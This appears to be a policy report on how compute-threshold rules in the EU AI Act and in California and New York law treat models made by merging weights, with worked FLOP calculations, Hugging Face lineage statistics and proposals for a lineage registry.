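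An inspector who tests only whether a merged model refuses harmful requests can miss the loss of other safety skills. *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (2026) combined training in refusing jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, with training in judging the safety of medical requests. The merged models still refused 81 to 85% of jailbreaks but judged at most 12.9% of medical requests correctly. The refusal training dominated the merge because it had changed the weights more.

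### Lower thresholds for narrow models

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, since revoked, set a separate reporting threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA and proteins. This was a thousandth of its general threshold. A biological model can become very capable in its field with far less compute than a language model, whose training is spread across many subjects. EvolutionaryScale reported using just over 10^24 FLOP to train the largest version of ESM3, its 2024 protein model. That was about ten times the biological threshold and 1% of the general one.

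Merging would complicate a rule like this because of the word "primarily". If a developer merged a biological model with a language model and counted both models' training data together, the text would probably far outweigh the biological sequences. The merged model would then fall under the higher threshold, although it might still contain everything the biological parent had learned. A legislator could avoid this by applying the lower threshold to any merged model with a parent covered by it.

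For now, simply averaging weights is unlikely to produce such a model, because a protein model and a language model normally aren't built from the same base model and don't use the same tokens. Developers can more easily connect the two as separate programs, with the language model sending requests to the biological one. This doesn't merge any weights, so a rule about merged models wouldn't apply.

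### Can a small merge be dangerous?

The Japanese maths model shows that a merge can greatly improve one skill with little additional compute. The Japanese parent had trained on 100 billion tokens of Japanese text, which takes about 4 × 10^21 FLOP for a model of its size. If each question took about 400 tokens, testing all the candidate merges took another 6 × 10^18 FLOP. The merged model scored 52.0% on Japanese maths, compared with 18.0% for Llama 2 70B, a general model that took 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP to train. A threshold based on total compute would rank these two models in the wrong order for this skill, even if it counted the compute used to train all of the merged model's ancestors.

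This is mainly a weakness in how compute thresholds handle specialised skills, and it exists without merging. Fine-tuning one of the maths parents on the 1,069 Japanese questions raised its score from 18.4% to 43.2%. On the same assumption about length, the fine-tuning took only about 5 × 10^16 FLOP. Merging matters more when the training data is private or expensive, because someone who has only the finished models can still combine them. A rule could require tests of what the merged model can do, whatever its compute total.

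There is much less evidence for dangerous skills. These experiments on combining skills all used harmless stand-ins, such as Japanese arithmetic, letter puzzles and invented marriages. The WMDP test measured hazardous knowledge, but the models tested were merged with their own base models, not with specialists in different dangerous skills. None of the studies shows that merging specialists creates a hazardous ability that the parent models lacked.

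They don't rule it out either. Qwen2.5's results show that a merged model can carry out two separately learned procedures in sequence, and a harmful task could have that structure. But a real attack would require many more steps, accurate specialist facts and often laboratory experience, and the experiments with invented facts suggest that merging supplies such knowledge unreliably. There is better evidence for a less dramatic risk, that a merged model keeps its parents' hazardous knowledge but loses some of the training that made them refuse to share it.

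## The European Union's rule that a merged model carries its parents' compute

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explicitly mention merging and count the compute used to train the merged weights toward the merged model's total. They treat distillation very differently, and they do not specify how to count training that two parents share.

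### From Article 51 to the annex

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if the "cumulative amount of computation" used to train it exceeds 10^25 FLOP, but the article doesn't define what that amount includes. Recital 111, in the Act's explanatory preamble, includes computation for "activities and methods that are intended to enhance the capabilities of the model" before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Recitals guide the interpretation of an EU law but create no duties.

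The annex to the guidelines turns this into instructions for AI developers, which the Act calls providers. Paragraph 119 sets the general rule that providers should "account for all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". Paragraph 121 applies this rule to models made by merging or averaging weights, or by starting from existing weights. The total for such a model includes "the training compute used to train the combined model weights".

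Paragraph 122 lists compute that providers may leave out:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- tests that don't improve the model
- experiments that contribute only through what people learn from them
- training the parent models used in distillation
- training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers during reinforcement learning
- repeating calculations to save memory

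The practical rules work well for merges. Under paragraph 125, every operation counts equally, whatever the number format, so a provider can add up the compute of parents trained at different precisions. If each parent's figure is within the 30% error that paragraph 123 allows, their sum is too.

This rule applies to the model, not the training run, which avoids the problem that DiLoCo poses for treaties. All the training behind the final weights counts, however many runs it is counted as. An untuned FlexOlmo would carry its experts' compute even though nobody trained it after assembly. An earlier draft, the AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), gave a mixture-of-experts as its example of combining models. The final text gives merging and averaging instead, but its wording is broad enough to cover a mixture-of-experts too.

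The rule is less clear for the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, which helps determine whether a model is general-purpose. For models without systemic risk, paragraph 118 uses a narrower measure, the compute "directly contributing to parameter updates in the model", and paragraph 121 refers only to the cumulative total. A parent's training more naturally counts under this measure, because it produced the weights that the new model uses, but a provider could argue that it updated a different model. Alibaba's Marco-Mini exceeds 10^23 FLOP only if its parent's training counts.

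The Commission acknowledges on its summary page, *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, that the guidelines are not legally binding, though they will guide its enforcement. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A provider who challenged paragraph 121 might argue that recital 111 covers methods *intended* to enhance *the model*, whereas whoever trained a parent model may have known nothing about the later merge. The Commission could reply that "cumulative" would mean little if a developer could reset the compute count by averaging two models.

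### The same parents, merged or distilled

Suppose two developers each train a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP per model. Neither model reaches the threshold. If the models share no earlier training and someone averages their weights, the merged model carries 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and the presumption applies.

Now suppose someone uses the same two models as teachers for a student with 20 billion parameters, trained on 5 trillion tokens. Training the student takes 6 × 10^23 FLOP. The 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP that trained the teachers doesn't count, but running them probably does. Paragraph 120 includes the compute used to generate synthetic data that isn't publicly accessible, even for data the developer discards. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter per token, so if both teachers process every token, the extra compute is

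2 × 2 × (100 × 10^9) × (5 × 10^12) = 2 × 10^24 FLOP.

The student's total is then 2.6 × 10^24, less than a quarter of the merged model's.

This difference doesn't reflect how capable the models are. If the parents started from different random weights, their plain average would most likely be useless but would still carry the full 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, while the student would probably work well.

However, the student's total may already be high enough. If distillation saves 60% of training compute, as in the results Pistillo and Villalobos plotted, this student would match an ordinary model trained with about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is less than the guidelines already attribute to it. Adding the teachers' training would raise the total to 1.46 × 10^25 FLOP, almost ten times the compute of that ordinary model.

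Other evidence suggests that models can learn particular skills from generated data with far less compute. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1.3-billion-parameter model whose score on a school mathematics test rose from 45% to 68% after fine-tuning on synthetic data, which took about 2% as much compute as its original training. No general rule about teacher models would make a compute total reflect a gain like that.

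The Commission gives no reason for the distillation exclusion, but Erben and colleagues describe a practical difficulty that would support it. Even if a developer could show that a teacher had improved a student, nobody has a reliable way to calculate how much of the teacher's compute that improvement represents. The student's developer may also not know the teacher's compute, especially if another company runs the teacher.

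The exclusion also matters less when one company trains both models. Paragraph 23 treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model, and it lists distillation among the techniques that make models hard to separate. If a company's teacher is above 10^25 FLOP, a student the company distils from it would seem to stay under the teacher's obligations. The law firm commentary *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) likewise concludes that smaller variants of a general-purpose model remain general-purpose models. That reading is hard to apply when a different company trains the student, and the student's compute count leaves out the teacher's training.

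### Whether a shared ancestor counts once or twice

Most models whose weights average well share an ancestor, and the guidelines don't specify whether to count that ancestor's training compute once or once per parent. "The training compute used to train the combined model weights" could mean all the training that produced those weights, with each operation counted once, or the sum of the parents' individual totals.

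If two parents with a shared ancestor each took 6 × 10^24 FLOP, adding their totals gives 1.2 × 10^25, while counting each operation once gives 1.2 × 10^25 minus the ancestor's compute. If the ancestor took 2 × 10^24 FLOP or more, the merged model is above the 10^25 threshold under the first reading but not the second. If the parents are fairly light fine-tunes of a base that took 5.5 × 10^24 FLOP, the two totals are 1.2 × 10^25 and 6.5 × 10^24, a gap too large for the 30% error margin to cover.

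Counting the ancestor's compute once fits the rest of the text better. The general rule concerns compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, and the ancestor's developer used that compute only once. Paragraph 23 supports the same reading when a provider merges its own fine-tunes, since they all belong to one model with one pre-training run. Cohere, for example, never made a separate model in the Commission's sense, so it would be strange to count Command A's pre-training 36 times. Repeated counting can also inflate the total greatly in community merges, where people merge models that are already merges.

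### Notifying the Commission and contesting the presumption

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The notification must give the compute total to two significant figures and explain how the provider estimated it. The provider must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

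This timetable assumes a large, planned training run. The European Commission expects providers to estimate total compute before pre-training starts, so it can learn of a model months before the model exists. Someone may, however, decide to merge two finished models and do it the same afternoon. The two-week limit still applies, but the provider could easily notify the Commission after the merged model is finished.

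The provider can contest the presumption by including evidence in its notification that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. For a merged model, the best argument will often be that it lacks high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The provider could use benchmark scores to show that a merge is no better than its parents. The standard rises as the leading models improve, so this argument should become easier to make for a model of any given ability.

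The provider has the burden of proof, though, and the Commission will also consider how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold. Counting a shared ancestor twice would therefore trigger the presumption and also weaken the provider's case. The Commission won't accept safety measures as a reason to exempt a model that has high-impact capabilities. The provider's duties end only when the Commission informs the provider that it has accepted the arguments.

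If the compute count is too low, the Commission can also designate the model on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. This could bring a highly capable student under the same duties, but the Commission would first have to notice it.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers who break these rules, including those who fail to notify it. A merged model's provider could therefore be fined because of a compute total that depends on how the Commission interprets paragraph 121. This does not settle who counts as the provider when the weights come from other developers.

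### The expert advice on merging

Erben and colleagues wrote their report for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. The Commission consulted the centre's pool of experts while drafting the guidelines, but the report came out after the guidelines, in October 2025. It represents the views of the four experts who wrote it, not the Commission's.

One proposal counts all computation that directly contributes to weight updates in the final model. In unclear cases, computation counts if it updates the final model's weights or produces training inputs that depend on the model's current state. Providers could leave smaller activities out of detailed tracking if these together make up less than 20% of the total. A merge of six fine-tunes that each added 1% to the compute of a shared base model would qualify, so its total would be close to the base model's.

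For merging, Erben and colleagues recommend counting a shared base once and adding each parent's unique compute. If a developer averages snapshots from one training run, only the new training between snapshots counts. This lineage count resolves the ambiguity in the guidelines. Erben and colleagues also warn that even this total tends to overstate what a merged model can do, because combining models brings diminishing returns. The experiments on averaging support this warning.

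Their advice on mixture-of-experts models is weaker. They ask whether ten models of 10^25 FLOP each, assembled into a mixture-of-experts, should count as 10^26. They recommend counting only the largest part because, by analogy with an ensemble, they argue that such a model mainly uses abilities its parts already have. The table applies both sets of rules to the two parents of 6 × 10^24 FLOP, before any further training of the merged models.

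| New model | Commission's guidelines, FLOP | Erben and colleagues, FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Average, no shared ancestor | 1.2 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| Average, shared ancestor of 4 × 10^24 | 8 × 10^24 or 1.2 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^24 |
| Mixture-of-experts, same shared ancestor | 8 × 10^24 or 1.2 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^24 |
| Student learning from both parents' probabilities | 2.6 × 10^24 | 2.6 × 10^24 |

Erben and colleagues thus give the mixture-of-experts model a lower compute total than the averaged model, although the experiments suggest it keeps more of what its parents learned. The advice also conflicts with the report's own rule for models that handle several kinds of data, such as text and images. Under that rule, a developer who trains the components separately and then combines them adds up the compute of every component.

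They recognise that counting only the largest part could let a developer hide compute by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones. They chose the rule because it was practical and they had seen no evidence of this happening, and they would reconsider it if developers began to exploit it. The Commission's broader wording is safer here because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing the problem in time.

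### How counting rules influence model design

Erben and colleagues warn that any detailed counting rule gives developers a reason to prefer designs for which it counts less compute. They add that overcounting can discourage useful techniques such as merging, which some leading developers routinely use to combine parallel branches of training, as Meta did for Llama 3.

Both effects could arise under the Commission's rules, which count the parents' compute toward an averaged model but leave out the teachers' training when a model is distilled. A company that wanted to combine two models' skills in one would have a regulatory reason to choose distillation even where merging was technically better. It is unclear how often this would change a decision, because the EU imposes duties above its threshold rather than a ban, and companies already have good reasons to distil, since a small student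 is cheaper to run.

Erben and colleagues include computation by default because a general principle is harder to design around than a list of techniques. But a principle alone doesn't resolve cases like the shared ancestor, and they also give specific advice on merging, distillation and several other techniques. They suggest that regulators look for models that perform unusually well for their declared compute. That check would flag many distilled models whose providers had followed the rules, and it would miss a merged model that performs poorly and has an inflated compute total.

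They also recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, so that the AI Office can concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. A merged model would then need 17 unrelated parents of 6 × 10^24 FLOP each to exceed the threshold. One could infer very little about the capability of a single model trained with 10^26 FLOP from an average of that many models.

### No revision by late August 2026

The European Commission did not revise the counting rules in the year after it published them. Its download page still offered the July 2025 documents on 25 August 2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's update, gives two 2026 dates for the guidelines, 28 April and 18 July, but it describes the July 2025 contents, so the dates are probably mistakes. It also describes the summer 2026 amendments to the Act, which mainly concern high-risk systems and banned uses and do not change how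 providers count compute.

Enforcement has begun under the original text. The AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission can amend the guidelines itself, without changing the Act, and adding one sentence to paragraph 121 would settle whether a shared ancestor's compute counts only once.

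## Community merges on Hugging Face and the case for declared lineage

Any rule for counting a merged model's compute would apply to far more people than the few companies that train large models. Hugging Face, a website where anyone can publish AI models, held 3,265,679 of them on 23 November 2026, according to *Spanner* (2026). Hobbyists and small firms download fine-tuned models from the site, merge them and upload the results. *Model Merging* notes that they often have no access to the data used to fine-tune the parent models. They also may not know how much compute was used to train those models.

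Many people who post merges on Hugging Face use mergekit, a free program from Arcee AI. The user writes a short recipe that names the parents, the merging method and its settings, and the program builds the new model. Mergekit also has a web version, and the mergekit-community account holds models people have made with it. One of these, *mergekit-slerp-eundxnq*, takes up 16.1 GB, while its recipe takes up 433 bytes. At two bytes per parameter, the model has about 8 billion parameters, and a home computer can merge models of this size. Song and Zheng report that merged models have reached the top of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking of open-weight models.

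### How many merges, and from which ancestors

Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026) provide the best recent count of merges in *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*. They collected the records of all 2,556,240 models on Hugging Face on 3 February 2026 and built a family network of the 685,139 with usable declarations of lineage. The network contained 14,455 merges, about 2% of the total, compared with 243,502 fine-tunes.

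Merging is more common among language models than that share suggests. Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025) found in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* that it is about 35 times more common for language models than for vision models. Using data from July 2025, Cebrian (2026) counted 11,594 merge links from text-generation models to their descendants, against 22,928 fine-tuning links, in *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families*. Each merged model has links to at least two parents, so there are fewer merged models than merge links.

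These counts depend on what uploaders declare, and "merge" has a loose meaning in the site's records. Wei and colleagues cite Nvidia's Eagle2.5-8B, among other examples. Its listed parents include an image model and a language model, which have different architectures, so Nvidia can't simply have averaged them. Merges may also be undercounted, since a table of derivatives on Hugging Face shows zero merges for every developer.

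*Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025) traced 109,211 models and found that most fine-tuning chains ended within two generations. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) studied 1.86 million models and found some family trees nearly 40 generations deep, although they followed only the first-listed parent of each merge.

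In the supply-chain study, 90% of the models traced descend from only 161 base models. According to a Hugging Face report that Constellation Research quotes, Alibaba's Qwen family had 151,448 derivatives of all kinds by summer 2026, the most of any family, followed by Google's models with 82,506. The same report implies about 32,000 for Meta's Llama. Alibaba's own figure for Qwen, published in Fortune (2026), is more than 300,000, but it may include models published elsewhere or models that don't name Qwen as a parent.

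### One ancestor counted fourteen times

Community merges usually combine fine-tunes of one popular base, and a summed-parent rule is least accurate for merges of this kind. Take the earlier example of a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, which is roughly how Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B. It took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. Suppose fourteen hobbyists each fine-tune it on 100 million tokens, which takes 4.8 × 10^18 FLOP, and someone averages the results. The summed-parent rule gives

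14 × (7.2 × 10^23 + 4.8 × 10^18) ≈ 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP,

which is above the EU's threshold. A lineage count gives

7.2 × 10^23 + 14 × (4.8 × 10^18) ≈ 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP.

Together, the fourteen fine-tunes added less than 0.01% to the base model's compute. Nearly all of the first total comes from counting the same pre-training fourteen times.

In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) merged up to twelve public fine-tunes of each of four base models, including Llama 3.1 8B. Under a summed-parent rule, the twelve-parent Llama merge would count as about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP, and two more parents would put it over the threshold. Yet task arithmetic, the only method that reliably improved on the base models, generally raised the average score on 16 benchmarks by less than 1%.

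Repeated merging inflates the total further, as it did for Command A. If each merge has two parents from the previous generation, the total for the example base would pass 10^25 FLOP after four generations.

Some published merges are barely distinct models. One account on Hugging Face has a series of 4-billion-parameter merges whose names differ only in λ, the scaling factor in task arithmetic. In one, λ is zero, so if the name is accurate, the merge is an unchanged copy of the base model. A summed-parent rule would still assign this copy the full compute of every parent in the recipe.

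### Exemptions and what they could shelter

Legislators could keep a summed-parent rule and exempt small merges, for example those whose parents added little compute to a shared ancestor. The rule would count the ancestor once and ignore the parents' separate training if it totaled less than, say, 15% of the ancestor's compute, the level Pistillo and Villalobos suggest for fine-tuning. This would exempt the fourteen hobbyists, even if each had added 1% of the base model's compute, for a total of 14%.

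A deliberate project could also use the exemption by training right up to the allowance, but it would gain little. If the ancestor is below the threshold and all later training uses at most 15% of the ancestor's compute, the true total is at most 1.15 times the threshold. That error is smaller than the 30% the EU already accepts in compute estimates. As with upcycling, the allowance would have to apply to all training since the ancestor, including training before earlier merges.

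Regulators could also exempt merges of public parents. Anyone can already download the parents, and a regulator can examine them, while the person merging them may have no way to find out how much compute their training used. But this exemption would not limit the total compute used to train a merged model's parents. Several developers could plan their training together, as FlexOlmo's data owners do, publish models that are each below the threshold, and then combine them. The exemption would also encourage developers to publish weights they might otherwise keep secure.

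Restricting the exemption for merges of public models to parents from unconnected developers would require evidence of who had worked together, which is as hard to get here as under a common-purpose test. Capping the compute used to train the public parents separately would be simpler, and would make this exemption much the same as the one for small added compute.

Exempting merges that perform no better than their best parent fits the purpose of a threshold more closely, since compute is only a proxy for capability. Most of the methods that Hitit and colleagues tested would produce models that qualify. But an average score can conceal a large gain in one skill. In the same study, merging twelve fine-tunes of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model raised the score on one physical reasoning test by 13%. A developer who chose the tests could leave out the one that would reveal such a gain.

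The timing of the test also matters, because a newly assembled mixture-of-experts model may perform badly until its developer trains the router. The exemption would therefore have to lapse with any further training, and someone other than the developer would need to run the tests, which is a lot of work for a rule meant to spare hobbyists.

A lineage count removes most of the need for exemptions, because under it the fourteen-parent merge falls far below the EU's threshold. But to apply the count, a regulator has to know which parents share which ancestors.

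### What the base-model field records

Hugging Face already collects some of this information. According to its *Model Cards*, uploaders can declare a model's lineage in its model card, a text file that describes the model. They enter the parent's Hugging Face name in a field called base_model, or list two or more names for a merge. The site then infers whether the new model is a fine-tune, an adapter, a merge or a quantized copy (one with weights rounded to save memory), though uploaders can also specify the relation themselves. The model's page shows these relations as a model tree, with links to the model's parents and descendants.

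The field is optional and nobody verifies it. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes the site's family records as almost entirely "on the honor system". The field names the parent model but doesn't specify which version of its files the developer used, and it contains nothing about compute.

In March 2026, only 25.8% of 2,751,212 Hugging Face models had lineage tags, according to *TensorDex* (2026). Some of the others have no parent to declare because their developers trained them from scratch. But even among the most downloaded fifth of models, which a regulator would care about most, 54.3% had no tags. *TensorDex* also notes that users often copy these tags from other models or edit them in ways that misstate the lineage.

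Uploaders also often omit how one model was made from another. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) covers 317,133 language models that were on the site in January 2025. For 52.7% of them, the uploader hadn't indicated whether the model was a fine-tune, a merge or something else. The researchers trained a program to predict the missing entries from each model's tags and configuration file. With the predictions filled in, the number of traceable chains rose from 31,795 to 131,788, and many merges that had appeared isolated became part of longer sequences. The predictions are sometimes wrong, so they are more useful for finding gaps than for calculating anyone's compute.

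Better model cards wouldn't fill every gap. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (2026) reconstructed the dependencies of several recent open models from cards, technical reports and code. At least 59% of the 9,112 links it found were missing from the cards. Olmo 3 Instruct had 409 ancestors, including both models and datasets, up to eight steps back. Many of those models probably only generated or graded training data, so a lineage count based on weights would leave them out.

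### What a registry would need to record

A registry for a law or treaty would need to record at least four things about each model: a hash of its weights, the hashes of its parents, the compute added in producing it from those parents, and the method used. A hash is a short code calculated from a file. Changing even one weight changes the hash, so a hash, unlike a name, identifies one exact set of weights.

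Recording the compute of each step matters more than recording each model's total. If c(m) is the compute that model m added at its own step, the two counting rules are

summed-parent total: S(m) = c(m) + the sum of S(p) over each parent p

lineage count: C(m) = c(m) + the sum of c(a) over each distinct ancestor a

In the example below, two developers fine-tune the same base model to make A and B. Someone averages A and B to make M, and someone else averages M with A to make N.

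| Model | Parents | Compute added, FLOP | Method | Summed-parent total | Lineage count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | None | 7.2 × 10^23 | Pre-training | 7.2 × 10^23 | 7.2 × 10^23 |
| A | Base | 2 × 10^22 | Fine-tuning | 7.4 × 10^23 | 7.4 × 10^23 |
| B | Base | 3 × 10^22 | Fine-tuning | 7.5 × 10^23 | 7.5 × 10^23 |
| M | A, B | Negligible | Plain mean | 1.49 × 10^24 | 7.7 × 10^23 |
| N | M, A | Negligible | Plain mean | 2.23 × 10^24 | 7.7 × 10^23 |

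A registry that held only the compute totals for A and B would not show how much compute was counted in both. If it recorded each step separately, a program could calculate the total under either rule, and developers wouldn't have to declare everything again if the law changed.

Copies also need entries, because a quantized or re-saved copy has a different hash from the original even though nobody has trained it further. The third-largest source of derivatives on Hugging Face is Unsloth, which publishes such copies of other developers' models. If A's developer names Alibaba's original Qwen model as the parent and B's developer names Unsloth's copy, the registry would count the pre-training twice unless another entry links the copy to the original. The same problem arises when two parents branch from a checkpoint that its developer never registered.

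Hobbyists could do much of this with little work. A mergekit recipe already lists the parent models and the merge method, and mergekit could add the hashes. SPDX and CycloneDX, two standards for listing a software product's components, now cover AI models and their lineage, although Ajibode and colleagues point out that the repositories often lack the information to fill them in. The hardest figure to get is the compute used to train the base models, which only their developers know precisely. But if 90% of derivatives descend from 161 base models, a regulator could check the entries for those models individually and rely on automatic checks for most of the rest.

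### Who would run it and how it would catch false entries

Hugging Face is the obvious place to collect lineage declarations for open-weight models, because it has the files and could require a declaration at upload. But it can't compel a company to hand over training records, and developers can publish elsewhere. A regulator such as the EU's AI Office can demand records and impose fines, but it couldn't review every upload by hand. The site grew by about 2,400 models a day between the counts by Wei and colleagues in February 2026 and *Spanner* in November. A workable arrangement would be for the site to collect the declarations and the regulator to investigate models near a threshold. A treaty would also need a body that all its members trusted to hold entries for unpublished models, since companies and governments would want to keep those secret.

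The counting rule affects how willing developers are to declare a merged model's parents. Under a summed-parent rule, each additional parent raises the total, so developers have a reason to leave some out. A lineage count counts shared training only once, so declaring a common ancestor lowers the total. The law could sum the parents' full totals by default and subtract shared training only when the developer documents it. That would give developers a reason to declare common ancestors, though it would also give some a reason to claim false ones.

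Tests for common descent can catch an invented ancestor if the inspector has the weights. Bin Adil and Aamir also check the merge recipe. Most merges are close to weighted sums of their parents, so the program compares a sample of the merged model's weights with the corresponding weights in possible parents and calculates the shares that fit best. For one merge made with DARE-TIES, its estimates were within 0.011 of the published shares. The program uses 100 to 300 MB of data from a typical 7-billion-parameter model, so a site could run such checks on many models.

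A registry should be careful about accusing developers of wrongdoing. In July 2025, an anonymous group published evidence that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied it, the group's analysis disappeared from the web, and no neutral body could repeat it. A registry would need an appeals process and staff who could rerun a disputed test.

None of these tests can measure how much compute went into a model. A developer who names the right parents but reports only half the compute used would pass all of them. To catch this, a regulator would need chip logs, cloud bills or other training records, at least for the entries that bring a model close to a threshold.

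The registry would also miss weights that nobody publishes or declares. Horwitz and colleagues write that private repositories in companies and laboratories hold many more models than public ones. A company could merge several private models, publish only the result and claim to have trained it from scratch. The recipe check wouldn't help, because it needs the parents' weights for comparison. The registry also wouldn't reveal undeclared distillation, which passes on no weights. A treaty would have to require developers to register when they start training, whether or not they intend to publish, and inspectors would need evidence from chips and data centres to find developers who never registered.

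## Who is responsible for a model merged from other developers' weights

A model's compute total has legal consequences only if someone has duties when it exceeds a threshold. The company that trained the model normally has those duties if the model was trained as a whole. If the model was merged, the original developers may not know about the merge, and whoever merged the weights may have done almost no computing.

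In 2025, for example, the German firm TNG Technology Consulting merged three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and published the result on Hugging Face under an open licence. TNG said its model was about 20% faster than DeepSeek's original R1, according to VentureBeat's *Holy smokes! A new, 200% faster DeepSeek R1-0528 variant appears*. DeepSeek did nearly all the training, but TNG chose how to combine the models and released the result.

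### One merge, four companies

Responsibility gets harder to assign when the parent models come from several developers. Suppose an American developer trains an open-weight model with 7 × 10^24 FLOP. A Chinese developer and a French one each train a copy with another 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP and publish the result. A German firm then averages all three models and uploads the merged model to Hugging Face under its own name. If the models have 100 billion parameters, the averaging takes about 3 × 10^11 operations.

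The parent models share an ancestor, as models normally must for their weights to average well. None of the parents exceeds the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, since the two larger ones took 9.8 × 10^24 each to train. The merged model exceeds the threshold whether each operation is counted once (1.26 × 10^25 FLOP) or the parents' totals are added up (2.66 × 10^25 FLOP).

### Is the German firm a provider?

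The AI Act places its duties for general-purpose models on the provider, which is whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name. Publishing a model for free can count as putting it on the market, but only if it's done in the course of a commercial activity, a condition that may exclude hobbyists. Hugging Face isn't the provider of models that other people upload.

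The Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies another developer's model becomes a provider. Under paragraphs 60 to 71 of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a downstream modifier becomes the provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The "indicative criterion" is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. An earlier proposal set a fixed threshold of about 3 × 10^21 FLOP for models without systemic risk, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*.

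The Chinese and French developers each added 40% to the American model's compute, which is more than a third, so each is the provider of its own version. The German firm's averaging took less than a trillionth of that third. If only the averaging counts, the firm isn't the merged model's provider, and it is hard to see who else could be. The other three companies are providers of their own models, but they neither developed nor published the merged one. Nobody would then have to notify the Commission about the merged model, even though it is above the threshold.

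The firm's position changes if the compute used to train the other parent models counts as "used for the modification". It may also depend on which parent counts as the original model. The table shows the modification's compute as a share of the original model's.

| What counts as the modification | American model as original | Chinese model as original |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's own operations | Practically 0% | Practically 0% |
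| Training that the original did not receive | 80% | 29% |
| Full training of the other two parents | 280% | 171% |

The guidelines don't settle whether the compute used to train the other parents counts towards the one-third test. The argument for counting it is that the annex includes the compute that trained merged weights in a model's cumulative total, and the one-third test uses the annex's meaning of training compute. The argument against is that the Chinese developer didn't use its compute for the German firm's modification, and may never have heard of the firm. Paragraph 66 also explains the criterion in terms of modifications that train a model on additional data, and averaging weights involves no such training.

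If a modifier can't know or estimate the original model's compute, and the original has no systemic risk, the limit falls back to a third of 10^23 FLOP. This doesn't help much with a merge, because a firm that lacks the compute figure for one parent model may well lack it for the others.

But compute is only an indication. The test is whether the model has changed significantly, and a merge that greatly improved the model's capabilities could meet it without any training. The annex also describes merging as a way in which a model "has been created", which fits the Act's definition of a provider as someone who develops a model. But the European Commission writes in its FAQ that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they pass the one-third mark. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that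 a later FAQ from the AI Office links responsibility to the level of modification and to operational control. Treating the German firm as the provider seems the better reading, because otherwise the rule that counts the parents' compute would often apply to nobody.

### What the firm would have to do

Even if the firm counts as a provider, it might have little to document. For modified models, recital 109 of the Act limits a provider's ordinary duties to the modification. The firm used no training data, so it would have none to summarise. The parent models' own summaries should cover the data they were trained on, but those summaries may not exist. In August 2026, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* found a published summary from only one Chinese provider, MiniMax.

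The duties for systemic risk would be much heavier. Paragraphs 70 and 71 impose them when someone becomes the provider of a modified model whose original already had systemic risk. None of the parent models in this example had systemic risk, so the German firm would owe these duties because of the merged model's own compute total. It would have to evaluate the model without having seen how it was trained, and it would lose the exemptions that the Act gives to open-source models without systemic risk.

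The guidelines are clearer when the developers work together. Under paragraph 51, if a consortium has different organisations develop a model for it and places that model on the market, the provider is usually the coordinator, or else the consortium itself. If the four companies had planned the merge together, as FlexOlmo's data owners do, the Commission would usually treat their coordinator as the provider. Paragraph 51 doesn't apply to most community merges, because the developers of the original models didn't work together as a consortium.

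### The same merge in California and New York

California and New York both set their thresholds at 10^26 FLOP, so their laws would apply only to a larger version of this merge. With ten times the compute, the American model would have taken 7 × 10^25 FLOP and the other two parents 9.8 × 10^25 each, all below the threshold. The merged model's total would be 1.26 × 10^26, which is above it.

California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts only the modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model" toward the total. If "the developer" means the German firm, the Chinese and French training might not count, because the firm didn't apply it, and the total could stay below the threshold. If the phrase covers every developer in the model's history, the merged model is a frontier model. The summary in Future of Privacy Forum's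 *California's SB 53* omits these words and describes the count only as cumulative, which makes the law appear clearer about merges than it is.

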